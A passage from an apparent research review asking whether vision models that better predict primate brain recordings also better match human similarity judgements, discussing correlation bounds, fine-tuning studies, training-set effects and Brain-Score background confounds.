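If models with higher brain scores also judged concepts more like people do, researchers could use one measure as a rough guide to the other. The evidence on this so far is mostly indirect. A direct test would score many models against brain recordings and human judgements of the same objects, then check whether the two scores correlate among models of similar size and training.

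*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* provides a clue, because the universality of a model's dimensions correlated with how well it predicted both macaque IT recordings (0.74) and human judgements (0.76). If both figures cover the same models, they limit what the correlation between brain prediction and human judgement can be:

$$0.74\times0.76 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.74^2)(1-0.76^2)} = 0.56 \pm 0.44$$

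The correlation must therefore lie between about 0.13 and 1, so it is positive but could be too weak to be useful. It might also come mostly from the difference between good and bad models, as the link between word prediction and brain scores sometimes does, and disappear among the best models.

Changing a model's judgements can change its similarity to the brain. E and colleagues fine-tuned their models on odd-one-out choices, then used RSA to compare them with fMRI recordings of four people looking at photographs. The similarity rose in all four people. However, most of the training examples came from other tasks with pictures, and those examples might have caused the rise. The brain maps also can't show where similarity fell, because the researchers set negative changes to almost zero, on the grounds that they were tiny.

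Other results suggest that neural scores and agreement with behaviour do not always rise together. In vision, agreement with primate behaviour keeps growing after neural scores level off. The choice of training pictures may also affect the two measures differently. Gokce and Schrimpf found a slightly higher limit on neural scores for networks trained on EcoSet than for those trained on ImageNet, but Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found that EcoSet models had severe difficulty matching human similarity judgements. This comparison is only suggestive because the two teams used different networks.

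Vankov and colleagues cite an experiment in which Malhotra and Bowers altered the images used in Brain-Score and found that models' predictions of brain activity depended largely on the backgrounds rather than the objects. A model could therefore do well on such a benchmark without representing the objects as people do.

Brain recordings may leave out a distinction that people make easily. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues describe a study by Jagadeesh and Gardner that compared people's odd-one-out choices with brain activity and neural networks. An object from a different category stood out in both brain activity and the networks, but neither distinguished natural pictures from artificially scrambled ones, which people easily tell apart. A model could therefore match the brain recordings on that distinction and still disagree with the people who were recorded.
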